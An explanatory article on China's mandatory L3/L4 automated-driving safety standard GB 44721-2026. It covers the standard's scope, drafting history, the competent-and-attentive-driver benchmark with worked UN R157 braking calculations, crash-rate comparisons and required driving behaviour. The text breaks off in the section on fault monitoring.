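# China's mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving (GB 44721-2026)

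## The standard in outline and the terms needed to read it

GB 44721-2026 is a Chinese national standard that sets safety requirements for road vehicles able to drive themselves under defined conditions. Its English title is *Intelligent and connected vehicle – Safety requirements for automated driving system*, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Of China's levels of driving automation, the standard covers Level 3 (L3), where a person must be ready to take over when asked, and Level 4 (L4), where the system itself brings the vehicle to safety if something goes wrong.

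No earlier mandatory standard in China dealt with how safely Level 3 and Level 4 systems drive. In April 2026 the law firm Sidley, in *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), still described the country's regulation of autonomous vehicles as fragmented and often dictated city by city, with no mandatory national safety rule. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's legislation and standards, lists a related mandatory standard that took effect on 1 January 2026, but it covers only the automated driving data recorder, the on-board device that stores what the system and its user did.

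The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates vehicle makers, organised the drafting of GB 44721-2026. The subcommittee on intelligent and connected vehicles within TC114, the national automotive standards committee, drafted the text, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then approved the standard.

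MIIT's announcement, reprinted in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), sorts the requirements into four groups. The first requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning an organisation and procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk, covering design, production and vehicles already on the road. The second requires the automated driving system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive driver, and includes detailed driving requirements based on that benchmark. The third contains rules on signals and user information that are meant to prevent misuse. The fourth covers how safety is demonstrated. Inspectors review the manufacturer's organisation and its safety case, a structured file of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough, and an independent laboratory runs confirmation tests.

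### Which vehicles and systems it covers

The standard applies to vehicles in categories M (passenger) and N (goods). Category M includes cars and buses, and category N includes light, medium and heavy trucks, according to USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). The standard therefore covers private saloons with an L3 motorway function, robotaxis and driverless trucks.

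The standard does not cover automated parking systems, and MIIT opened consultation on a separate mandatory standard for them in October 2026. Level 2 systems, which assist a driver who stays in charge, have their own mandatory standard. It applies from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

GB 44721-2026 does not cover Level 5, a system that could drive without limits on road or weather. The recommended standard it replaces, GB/T 44721-2024, did cover Level 5. Code of China's English translation, *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), defines an ADS as any system at Level 3 or above, including fully automated driving, and its scope clause does not exclude parking.

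Few vehicles on the road currently fall within the standard's scope. *强制国标落地，高阶自动驾驶驶入规范化发展新阶段* (Mu Zi, 2026), a trade-press article, puts the penetration of Level 2 systems in Chinese passenger cars above 70 per cent. Only two L3 models obtained conditional market permission in 2025, and L4 vehicles ran mainly in demonstration services such as robotaxis, long-haul freight and site shuttles.

### One motorway trip at three levels

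Suppose a driver joins a motorway, plans to exit after 40 kilometres, and will pass through roadworks on the way where the lane markings are missing.

At Level 2, the car steers and adjusts its speed while the driver supervises. The national automotive committee's drafting note for the Level 2 standard, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), defines a Level 2 system as one that continuously controls the vehicle's lateral and longitudinal motion but can only partly detect and respond to objects and events. The driver must notice hazards such as roadworks, judge whether the system is handling them, and step in unprompted if it is not. For this reason, MIIT's draft of the standard does not count Level 2 as autonomous driving. China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* reports that the ministry also wanted to curb marketing terms such as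 "zero takeover", which could lead drivers to pay less attention.

At L3 the system also does the detecting and responding. On the open stretch it keeps its lane, brakes for slower traffic and reacts when another car cuts in. The driver does none of this but must stay able to resume driving. If the system cannot handle missing lane markings, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must promptly resume driving. If the driver does not respond, the system carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters and chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, told Xinhua that the target for L3 is to stop at the side of the road, clear of traffic (Tang, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*).

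At L4, nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over. The system drives through the roadworks if it can, and otherwise performs the minimum risk manoeuvre without relying on anyone inside. Sun told Tang that the aim is then to stop in a safe area where the vehicle does not obstruct traffic, which Sun called a higher requirement than the one for L3.

For most of the forty kilometres, an onlooker could not tell the three cars apart. The level describes how work is divided between the person and the system, especially who has to notice a problem and who has to deal with it. A smooth ride at Level 2 is not evidence that the car could do either job alone.

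### The driving task and its conditions

The dynamic driving task consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it from moment to moment. It does not include choosing a destination. China's classification of levels, GB/T 40429-2021, is based on this term. Its English version, *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), defines driving automation as the vehicle continuously performing part or all of the dynamic driving task. Systems up to Level 2 perform part of it, and systems from Level 3 upwards perform all of it.

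Design operating conditions are the roads, weather, speeds, vehicle state and user state for which the manufacturer designs the system. One L3 car might work only on motorways in dry weather, while another might also work on urban expressways and in rain. Foreign rules more often use the term "operational design domain", which describes the vehicle's surroundings. The Chinese term also covers the condition of the vehicle and the person in it, so a driver who falls asleep can put an L3 system outside its design operating conditions even on a clear, empty road.

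GB/T 44721-2024 already tied the two terms together. Under its general requirements an ADS needs clearly specified operating conditions, may start only within them, and once active must perform the entire dynamic driving task. The same document, in Code of China's translation, supplies some smaller terms that help with the later requirements:

- An ADS is *inactive* when it does not control the vehicle's motion, *ready* when it is inactive but available for activation, and *active* when it controls the motion.
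- A *planned takeover event* is one that the system can anticipate, such as the approaching edge of the area in which it works.
- A *severe ADS failure* is the loss of a key component, for example the core computer. A *severe vehicle failure*, such as a loss of power or brakes, impairs the human driver as much as the system.

The 2026 standard revises the chapter on terms, though MIIT's announcement still refers to ready and active states.

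### Why a GB standard binds and a GB/T standard does not

China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory ones, which carry the prefix GB, and recommended ones, marked GB/T. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard, whereas the state only encourages companies to adopt recommended ones.

In practice, a recommended standard can acquire legal weight when a regulation, permit or contract relies on it, as *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* points out. For example, the confirmation tests in GB 44721-2026 follow three recommended (GB/T) standards, for track, road and simulation testing, so a carmaker that wants to put its L3 model on the market effectively has to follow them.

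The prohibition takes effect through type approval, which is official permission to make and sell a vehicle model. The authority grants approval after the manufacturer has shown that the model meets the rules, and the approval covers the model rather than each individual car. According to SESEC, MIIT will enforce the new standard this way. Mu Zi writes that an L3 or L4 product that fails the requirements therefore cannot be approved for sale, and that before the standard, such products depended more on manufacturers vouching for their own safety.

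### From recommendation to mandatory standard

*China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) describes GB/T 44721-2024 as the country's first comprehensive set of technical specifications for advanced self-driving systems, though a non-binding one. In 2025, MIIT had the automotive committee start work on a mandatory successor. The ministry's announcement attributes this to the industry's rapid development and mentions the two L3 models that obtained conditional permission that year. SESEC (2026), summarizing the first draft, cites public concern about the safety of self-driving cars.

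MIIT released that draft on 12 February 2026, together with four other vehicle standards, and took comments until 13 April. Its project number, 20256778-Q-339, is still useful for finding the early documents. The draft drew on United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and on a UN global technical regulation on automated driving systems that was then unfinished.

On 16 March China notified the draft to the World Trade Organization, whose members inform one another of technical rules that may affect trade. *Nové notifikace* (2026), a weekly list from the Czech standards office ÚNMZ, records the notification as G/TBT/N/CHN/2231 and gives 15 May as the deadline for trading partners' comments, a month after the domestic consultation closed.

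The next version, the draft for approval, came out on 16 June. Its comment period ran from 17 to 24 June, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. The first draft had been open for comment for two months, so eight days left little room for substantive changes. During the same week, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the global technical regulation, according to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026).

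The standard was approved on 30 July and MIIT announced it on 4 August, but the text did not become public for almost four more weeks. Sina Auto's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026) dates the news of its appearance on the national standards platform to 31 August, and TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported it in English a day later. Detailed figures in press reports from June and July therefore come from drafts, and the final text may differ. GB/T 44721-2024 remains current until 1 July 2027, when the new standard replaces it in full.

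### What changed from 2024, part by part

The title changed from "general technical requirements" to "safety requirements", and the larger changes to the content also move toward safety. The 2024 version covered the manufacturer's safety organisation and the safety case in an annex, and a second annex, for information only, matched technical requirements to types of test. The new standard moves the manufacturer's duties into the main body and adds chapters on how inspectors check them. It also adds specific requirements for L3 systems on motorways and urban expressways, and for L4 systems.

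The table follows the chapter list in IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice from a Brussels research institute. The notice, dated 26 March, describes the standard as already published, but only the first draft existed then, so the chapter numbers are from that draft. Later versions seem to have kept the same structure. The eighteen revisions that LexisNexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists for the June draft match the chapter list almost item for item, and Sina Auto's short summary of the final text covers many of the same topics.

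| Part (early 2026 draft) | Subject | Place in GB/T 44721-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters 1–4 | Scope, references, terms, abbreviations | Chapters 1–3; abbreviations new |
| 5.1 | Dynamic driving task | Chapters 4 and 5, and 6.3 |
| 5.2 | Human-machine interaction | 6.2 and Chapter 7 |
| 5.3 | Information for users | Chapter 8 |
| Chapter 6 | Manufacturer's safety assurance, including the safety management system | Annex A.2 |
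| Chapter 7 | Inspection of that assurance | New |
| Chapter 8 | Inspection of the safety case | New |
| Chapter 9 | Confirmation tests | Annex B |
| Chapter 10 | When two vehicles count as the same type | New |
| Chapter 11 | Implementation of the standard | New |
| Annex A | Monitoring of the driver's ability to take over (L3) | 6.1 |
| Annex B | L3 on motorways and urban expressways | New |
| Annex C | L4 functions | New |
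| Annex D | Safety case | Annexes A.1 and A.3–A.6 |

Chapter 5 sets the general requirements, and Annexes A, B and C add further requirements by level. An L3 motorway system must meet Chapter 5 and Annexes A and B. An L4 robotaxi must meet Chapter 5 and Annex C, which includes rules on remote assistance, meaning help or information given from a distance while the vehicle's own system keeps driving. The draft has no annex for L3 driving on ordinary city streets, so a manufacturer of such a system would follow Chapter 5 and the monitoring rules in Annex A.

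## The human driver the system must match

According to MIIT's announcement, GB 44721-2026 requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver (合格且专注驾驶人) performing the dynamic driving task. The standard also prohibits the system from creating unreasonable safety risks for its users or other road users.

The adjective *hege* (合格) describes something that meets the required standard, so it can mean "qualified" or "competent". *Zhuanzhu* (专注) means concentrating. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* translates the phrase as "qualified and attentive driver", while SESEC uses "competent, attentive human driver". "Competent" is the more demanding reading, because people can hold a licence and still drive badly.

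Both English versions leave out that this driver is already performing the dynamic driving task. The omission matters at L3 because someone who looks up from a film after a takeover request, even if competent and now fully attentive, still needs some seconds to understand the traffic. On a natural reading, the clause compares the system with a person who was driving all along.

### A relative demand and an absolute one

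The first requirement is relative to what a good driver could have done. Suppose a child runs out from between parked vans, three metres in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. Nobody could stop in that distance, so the collision alone does not show that the system drove worse than the benchmark driver. But that driver might have slowed down before reaching the vans, so the comparison also has to include the seconds before an emergency.

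The second demand does not mention a driver, so it can cover dangers that no individual motorist presents. A whole fleet runs the same software, for example, and a faulty map update could make hundreds of cars brake hard at the same spot on the same morning. An authority could call that risk unreasonable even if the cars crashed less often than human drivers over a full year.

In safety engineering, "unreasonable risk" has a specific meaning. ISO 26262, the international standard on failures of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Applying that definition takes judgement as well as measurement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a paper on how to approve a system for deployment, also treats the decision as a risk assessment, in which the developer estimates the residual risk (what remains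 after all the safety measures) and somebody must decide whether it is acceptable. China's recommended standard, *GB/T 44721-2024*, already ruled out unreasonable safety risks in clause 4.7.

MIIT's announcement attaches no number to either demand, such as a reaction time, braking force or crash rate for the driver. The clause also sets no recognition rate, so some press reports were wrong to say that it requires 100 per cent recognition of objects on the road. Competent and attentive drivers sometimes miss things, such as a dark object on an unlit road, so a system could match them without perfect recognition. A ban on *unreasonable* risk also allows some risk to remain. A laboratory may well require a system to pass every run of a particular test, but passing a limited list of tests is a much weaker condition than recognising everything in traffic.

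### A driver written as equations

One way to make the benchmark measurable is to model the driver mathematically and place the model in the same traffic situation as the system. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the lane-keeping rule that China's drafters drew on, takes this approach. It applies at speeds up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex gives guidance on which collisions count as preventable, using models of a "competent and careful" driver.

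*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the two models in that annex. Both cover situations where another car cuts in, a car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. The model drivers can only brake, not steer.

In a cut-in, the first model allows the other car to drift up to 0.375 m to either side of the centre of its lane, since ordinary drivers wander that much. Once the car moves further, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins. Deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g) and stays there. The model driver brakes only if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, is below two seconds.

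Assuming the lane is 3.5 m wide and the other car is 1.9 m wide, the car's side reaches the lane marking when it is 0.8 m off centre. If the car moves sideways at 1 m/s, the model driver starts to perceive the risk about 0.4 seconds before it touches the line.

### The cut-in worked through

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car in the next lane, at a steady 40 km/h, starts to move across in front of it. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. The table shows how much the gap shrinks before the model driver slows to 40 km/h.

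| Phase | Duration | Closing speed at the end | Gap used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 20 km/h | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 20 km/h | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 11.8 km/h | 2.9 m |
| Full braking | 0.43 s | 0 km/h | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | | 10.0 m |

For a closing speed *v* in metres per second and a full deceleration *a*, the general formula for the gap needed is:

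*d* = 1.15*v* + (0.6*v* − 0.06*a*) + (*v* − 0.3*a*)² / 2*a*

The first term covers perception and delay, the bracket covers the build-up of braking, and the last term covers full braking. The formula holds for closing speeds above about 8 km/h, because at lower closing speeds the two vehicles reach the same speed before the brakes reach full force.

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 m, measured when the other car leaves its wandering zone. If the gap was 12 m and the system crashed, the crash counts as avoidable, because the model driver would have stopped closing in with 2 m to spare. If the gap was 8 m, the model driver would have crashed too, at a closing speed of about 18 km/h, so a crash would not put the system below the benchmark. The two-second rule makes no difference here, because at 10 m the time to collision is already 1.8 seconds, and with a much larger gap the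 model driver brakes later but still has enough room.

The driver's reaction time accounts for most of the 10 m. Cutting the deceleration to 4 m/s², a comfortable rate, raises the distance only to about 12 m. Doubling the closing speed to 40 km/h instead raises it to 24 m, because the car closes twice as much distance during each second of delay and has more speed to lose.

Machines can react faster than people. With the same brakes and a total delay of 0.2 seconds, a system would need only 4.7 m, so with a gap of 8 m it could avoid a crash that the model driver could not. If the benchmark were the only test, the manufacturer would not have to use that advantage. The United Nations regulation separately requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The ban on unreasonable risk in the Chinese clause could have the same effect, since an authority might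 reasonably object to a car that had time to brake and did not, even though a person would also have crashed.

### The model driver against real ones

The exact result of 10 m depends on the parameter values chosen. Olleja and colleagues point out that the UN regulation gives no sources or reasons for its values, though a document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association provides some background. They found no earlier study that had applied the UN models to crashes or near-crashes, so they conducted one themselves.

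The researchers used data from an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their daily journeys over two years. From 685 cut-in events in the project's database, they kept 38 near-crashes with data good enough to reconstruct. In each, another car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the real driver's braking from the record so that the car continued at constant speed, then tested when each model driver would brake.

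The first model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three of the 38 events. The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, grades the danger on a scale instead of using fixed thresholds. It brakes in proportion, at up to 4 m/s² while the risk is moderate and up to 6 m/s² once a collision is imminent. It usually braked much earlier than the real drivers, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements of the other car. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model does not behave like the careful driver it represents and that the second seems overly careful.

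The crash count is the weaker part of this evidence. All 38 events in the sample were near-crashes in which the real driver avoided a collision, so a model could only match the drivers' record or do worse. The sample also left out drivers who steered away and drivers who were distracted. The first limitation does not affect the difference in braking times, which is large enough to matter for regulators. If the model brakes later, more crashes count as unavoidable and the system is held responsible for fewer. The UN regulation contains both the late-braking and the early-braking model and states only that "guidance can be taken" from them.

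The UN models leave a further gap for China because they deal with braking on motorways, whereas GB 44721-2026 also covers robotaxis and delivery vehicles on city streets. Sun Hang, the drafter whom Tang interviewed, gave electric bicycles as an example of a test scenario that adapts the Chinese standard to local traffic. A model driver built for motorway cut-ins does not show how a human would respond to a rider who crosses a junction against the lights.

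### Other model drivers

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, built a stricter model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". It represents a sober, alert driver who never looks away from the developing danger. The reaction time varies with the situation. The simulated driver starts with an expectation, such as that an approaching car will give way, and reacts once enough evidence has built up against it. The driver therefore reacts quickly to sudden, obvious conflicts and more slowly to ambiguous ones, as people do.

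In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (2022), Waymo's researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested the model in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 cases where another road user had started the conflict, the NIEON driver avoided ten collisions (62.5 per cent) and Waymo's system avoided twelve (75 per cent). A difference of two crashes is too small to prove much about the system. The ten crashes that NIEON avoided are more informative, because they show how far an ideally attentive driver can differ from the people actually involved.

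Another industry proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, calculates the gap a car needs to stay safe if the car ahead brakes hard, and requires a response once the actual gap is smaller than that. Like the first UN model, it treats the driver as either not reacting or braking fully. Neither model accounts for easing off early, which is a large part of what careful drivers do.

*Concept and Capability Approval Method of Behavioral Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese proposal, suggests a way to measure what is "foreseeable and preventable", because the industry cannot agree on measurable acceptance criteria. It proposes using traffic statistics to decide which scenarios a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and a model of a driver's emergency reaction to decide which crashes were avoidable. For example, if a system crashed after another vehicle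 cut in with a gap of 12 m, the crash would count against the system, because cut-ins are common and the model driver could have avoided it. The method covers both approval before sale and assessment after an accident. The lead author works for Huawei, which supplies driving systems to carmakers and so has an interest in the criteria. Other authors come from a Shanghai vehicle-testing centre and Tsinghua University.

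### Comparing crash rates over a fleet

Comparing a system with a driver model tests one manoeuvre at a time, so it does not show how often the system gets into emergencies. A system that follows too closely may react very well in every emergency and still have too many of them. To account for this, analysts divide a fleet's crashes by the distance it has driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers on similar roads.

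The comparison between robotaxis and human drivers depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Robotaxi operators log even light contacts, while many people never report a scraped bumper, so counting every crash makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Researchers prefer to count crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which are more likely to be recorded for both groups. They also need human crash rates from the same cities and kinds of road.

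Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with rates drawn from crash records for human drivers in the same areas. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers the roughly 91 million kilometres that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of January 2025. The cars had 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer with cyclists, and 96 per cent fewer with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, but that figure is much less certain because there were few such crashes.

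Waymo's own staff carried out the study, which covers only that company's cars in four American cities. Its baseline represents the people who drive in those cities, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, whereas the benchmark in the Chinese clause is a competent driver who is concentrating.

Suppose, for example, that human drivers in a city cause 100 injury crashes over 100 million kilometres. Impaired or distracted drivers cover a tenth of the distance and cause 40 of the crashes. The remaining drivers cause 60 crashes over 90 million kilometres, a rate of 67 per 100 million. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 80 would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than the attentive one. A fleet with a rate 85 per cent below the average would have 15 crashes per 100 million kilometres, far fewer than either. The choice of baseline may not change the conclusion when results are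 as large as Waymo's, but it matters a great deal for a system that is only slightly better than average.

Chinese operators have mostly published headline figures. Baidu, for example, has said that its Apollo Go robotaxis have one-fourteenth the insurance claim rate of human drivers. If correct, this is impressive, but the ratio alone does not show how far the cars drove, which claims Baidu counted, or whether the human drivers used similar roads at similar speeds. Outsiders need those details to compare the figure with the standard's benchmark.

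Better Chinese data may become available. MIIT said in its announcement that it still plans to complete supporting standards, including one for a system to exchange and manage data on safety events. If manufacturers also have to report the distance driven with the system active, the authorities could calculate crash rates themselves.

Crash rates are of limited use at type approval. A new model has no record on public roads when its maker applies, and building a statistically convincing one takes an enormous mileage. Later software updates can also make an old record a poor guide to the current system. The human baseline is particularly hard to choose for L3 cars, because the system may drive only on motorways in good weather, where people also crash less often per kilometre. Comparing it with human driving on all roads would overstate its safety relative to human drivers.

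### Is an ideal driver too strict a benchmark?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. A benchmark that excludes these people is stricter than one that requires only that the roads become safer overall. Critics can fairly argue that a strict benchmark leads to more deaths if it delays a system that would already prevent many crashes. In the invented city above, a fleet with a rate of 80 would fail the Chinese test, even though replacing all human driving with it would prevent a fifth of the injury crashes.

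That calculation assumes that the system replaces the average driver, but it may replace a careful one. A sober, experienced motorist who switches on an L3 system, or a passenger who chooses a robotaxi over a professional taxi driver, could be worse off with a system that is only better than average. Other road users do not choose the system, which is another reason to require more than average performance. Traffic law also expects everyone to be fit to drive and to pay attention, so it would be inconsistent to approve a system against a benchmark that includes drunk driving.

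The benchmark may also be less strict in practice than it sounds. The first UN model, which is supposed to represent a competent and careful driver, crashed three times where ordinary volunteers had not. A carmaker's system could match that model and still be slower to brake than many real drivers. The strictness of the requirement depends more on the parameters an assessor uses than on the adjectives in the clause. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that China's industry plan aims for automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers by 2030, but that is a policy goal, not a condition for approval.

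### What a good average can hide

Automated systems make mistakes that people rarely make. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi operated by General Motors' Cruise unit. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the person about six metres. A competent and attentive driver would have known, or at least suspected, that somebody was under the car. An incident like this barely changes a fleet's crash rate, but it reveals a serious flaw in how the system assessed the situation.

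Some evidence also suggests that the safety advantage of automated vehicles varies with driving conditions. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found that automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident than human drivers in most of the situations examined. However, their odds were about five times as high as human drivers' at dawn or dusk, and about twice as high in turns. These figures are not crash rates, because the method compares accident reports and does not measure the distance driven in each condition, but they are a reason to examine low light and turning separately.

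Breaking the results down by type of crash, as Kusano and colleagues did, helps with this problem, but only for types that happen often enough to measure. A new kind of failure may appear once in many millions of kilometres. For such failures the second demand of the Chinese clause is more useful than the first, because an authority can call a particular defect an unreasonable risk without showing that the system's overall record is worse than a driver's.

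A driver model would have helped little in the Cruise case, since it would have compared the car's braking before the impact with a human driver's but not examined the decision to move off again. A model can show that a system brakes too late when a car cuts in, while fleet data can show that it gets into such conflicts too often.

### How much is left to the assessor

Without agreed numbers, assessors have considerable discretion in applying the clause. For the cut-in at 60 km/h with a gap of 9 m, an assessor who uses the first UN model would call the crash unavoidable, but one who prefers a model in which the driver eases off at the first sign of drifting might call it avoidable. Both could say they had applied the test of a competent and attentive driver. Their disagreement could decide whether a manufacturer can sell the vehicle.

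The international rules leave similar room for judgement. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the new UN rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. His explanation is in the session reports accompanying the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the talks on vehicle rules. The document gives explanations and examples to help assessors interpret the requirements, but it does not bind them.

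There are good reasons not to write a reaction time into the clause itself. An ADS may meet pedestrians, cyclists, lorries and roadworks, and no single number describes good driving in all of these. A fixed threshold would also encourage manufacturers to build for it. A number in a mandatory standard is slow to correct, and the UN models show that even specialists can choose values that do not match real drivers.

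China has narrowed the discretion in other ways. According to UNECE, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule adds more detailed provisions to the UN draft. MIIT's announcement mentions a uniform set of standardised test scenarios, so laboratories should at least test competing systems in the same situations. The ministry has also promised to explain the standard as it takes effect. That guidance could settle which driver model, if any, an assessor should use, and how to treat a crash that the system could have avoided but a person could not.

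## What the system must do on the road

The standard's detailed driving requirements, which SESEC describes as scenario-specific, are more useful to assessors applying the benchmark. They distinguish between ordinary driving, a developing hazard, a fault, and leaving the design operating conditions. The published figures for detection and lane changes come from the June 2026 draft. The 2024 recommended standard contains older versions of many of these duties, with explanatory notes.

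### Ordinary driving

Under *GB/T 44721-2024*, the system must determine its own position, locate other objects and measure the speed of those that move. A note lists what it commonly has to detect: the road's surface, lanes and edges; signs and traffic lights; vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles; weather and lighting; and digital signals such as wireless messages.

Under the June draft, the system must then adjust its speed to the risk and keep a suitable distance from other road users ahead and to the side, Zhang Bing (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *自动驾驶新国标公示,要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平*. The 2024 version also requires the system to obey traffic law, behave as other road users can reasonably expect, signal its intentions and avoid disrupting traffic flow.

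These duties can conflict. On Chinese motorways, a driver going faster than 100 km/h must by law stay at least 100 m behind the car ahead. At 120 km/h that is a three-second gap, and many people keep less. If the system obeys this rule, other cars will move into the gap, and braking firmly each time to restore the 100 m would disturb the traffic behind. A competent driver lets the gap reopen gradually, and the system should probably do the same.

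To obey traffic law, the system must also follow police officers' directions, which override traffic lights under China's Road Traffic Safety Law. At a junction, it has to recognise that a person standing in the road is an officer, read the gesture, and follow it even when it conflicts with a green light. It also has to work out whether the officer is signalling to its own lane or the next one.

The same law obliges other vehicles to give way to police cars, fire engines, ambulances and rescue vehicles on emergency duty. An automated driving system must detect the siren or flashing lights and then decide where to go. On a jammed street, it may need to edge over a lane marking that it would normally respect. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in 2023 in which robotaxis got in its crews' way. China is preparing a separate mandatory standard for testing whether automated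 vehicles follow traffic rules, and the draft has been open for comment since 3 September 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

### Manoeuvres the system must be able to perform

The June draft sets minimum capabilities for each level. Zhang reports that an L3 system must at least be able to cruise in its lane, change lanes and cross junctions other than roundabouts. The technology outlet Chaping (2026), in *开车可以不系安全带了？自动驾驶国标到底说了啥？*, says this list is for L3 systems that also drive in cities. That reading makes more sense, since a system that drives only on motorways would not encounter crossroads.

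For L4, the draft contains two alternative lists of manoeuvres. The shorter one covers lane cruising, lane changes and moving partly or fully into the next lane to get round an obstacle. The longer one adds reversing, U-turns and junctions other than roundabouts. Zhang does not say which roads each list is for, but the shorter one would suit a driverless lorry that stays on motorways and the longer one a robotaxi.

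Only the L4 lists include getting round an obstacle. An L3 car that comes up behind a broken-down van can ask its driver to take over, but an L4 car that couldn't get round it might wait there until someone moved the van.

A manufacturer can exclude roundabouts from the system's design operating conditions. The system must then plan a route around them or, at L3, hand over to the driver before reaching one. If the manufacturer includes roundabouts, the general benchmark applies there as it does everywhere else.

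Chaping points out that the most advanced driver assistance systems already on sale in China can do all of these manoeuvres. At L3 and L4, though, nobody is supervising the system to correct a poor lane change.

### A developing hazard

According to Zhang, the June draft requires the system to anticipate risks so that it gets into fewer dangerous situations, and to have a reasonable strategy for areas it cannot fully detect. The 2024 version lists three sources of such blind areas: the layout and range of the sensors, other vehicles or obstacles that block the view, and the shape of the road, such as a bend or the crest of a hill.

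Where parked vans might hide a child, the system's main protection is to slow down before anyone steps out. A system that reacted perfectly but never slowed for the vans would fail this requirement. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance by almost two-fifths, from about 12 m to 7.5 m, assuming a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s².

The 2024 version requires a reasonable strategy for objects that the system has detected but cannot identify. A dark shape on a motorway, for example, could be a plastic bag or a piece of lorry tyre. Braking hard for every such shape would cause rear-end crashes, but a system that ignored them all would eventually hit a tyre. Slowing gently while the sensors gather more evidence, and checking whether the next lane is free, would often meet the requirement.

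When a crash is unavoidable, the 2024 version requires the system to reduce injuries or losses, but it does not rank the people who might be hurt. In most cases this means braking as hard as possible, because halving the speed at impact removes three-quarters of the kinetic energy. The June draft also requires manufacturers to publish a description of what the system does in such a crash.

### After a collision

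The 2024 version requires the system to stop the vehicle once it detects a collision, unless the manufacturer has declared otherwise. That exception could cover a light knock on a level crossing, where stopping would be more dangerous than driving on. The June draft also requires the system to alert the people in the vehicle until the system has finished switching off or a user has acknowledged the alert.

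A duty to stop would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise case only if it also required the car to stay still until someone had checked around and underneath it. The alert helps only if someone is on board to respond, so it is more useful in a private L3 car than in an empty robotaxi.

A collision can be hard to detect. A crash with another car triggers the airbag sensors, but a lorry's accelerometers may barely register contact with a cyclist. In such cases the system has to combine any small jolt with camera footage from just before the impact, and treat the disappearance of a person who was there a moment earlier as a warning sign of a collision.

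### A fault

In Code of China's translation, the 2024 version requires the system to monitor itself continuously, both for failures and for whether it can still perform the whole dynamic driving task. The second check matters because equipment can get worse without breaking. For example, a lens can cloud over with age, or a parking bump can knock a radar slightly out of alignment.

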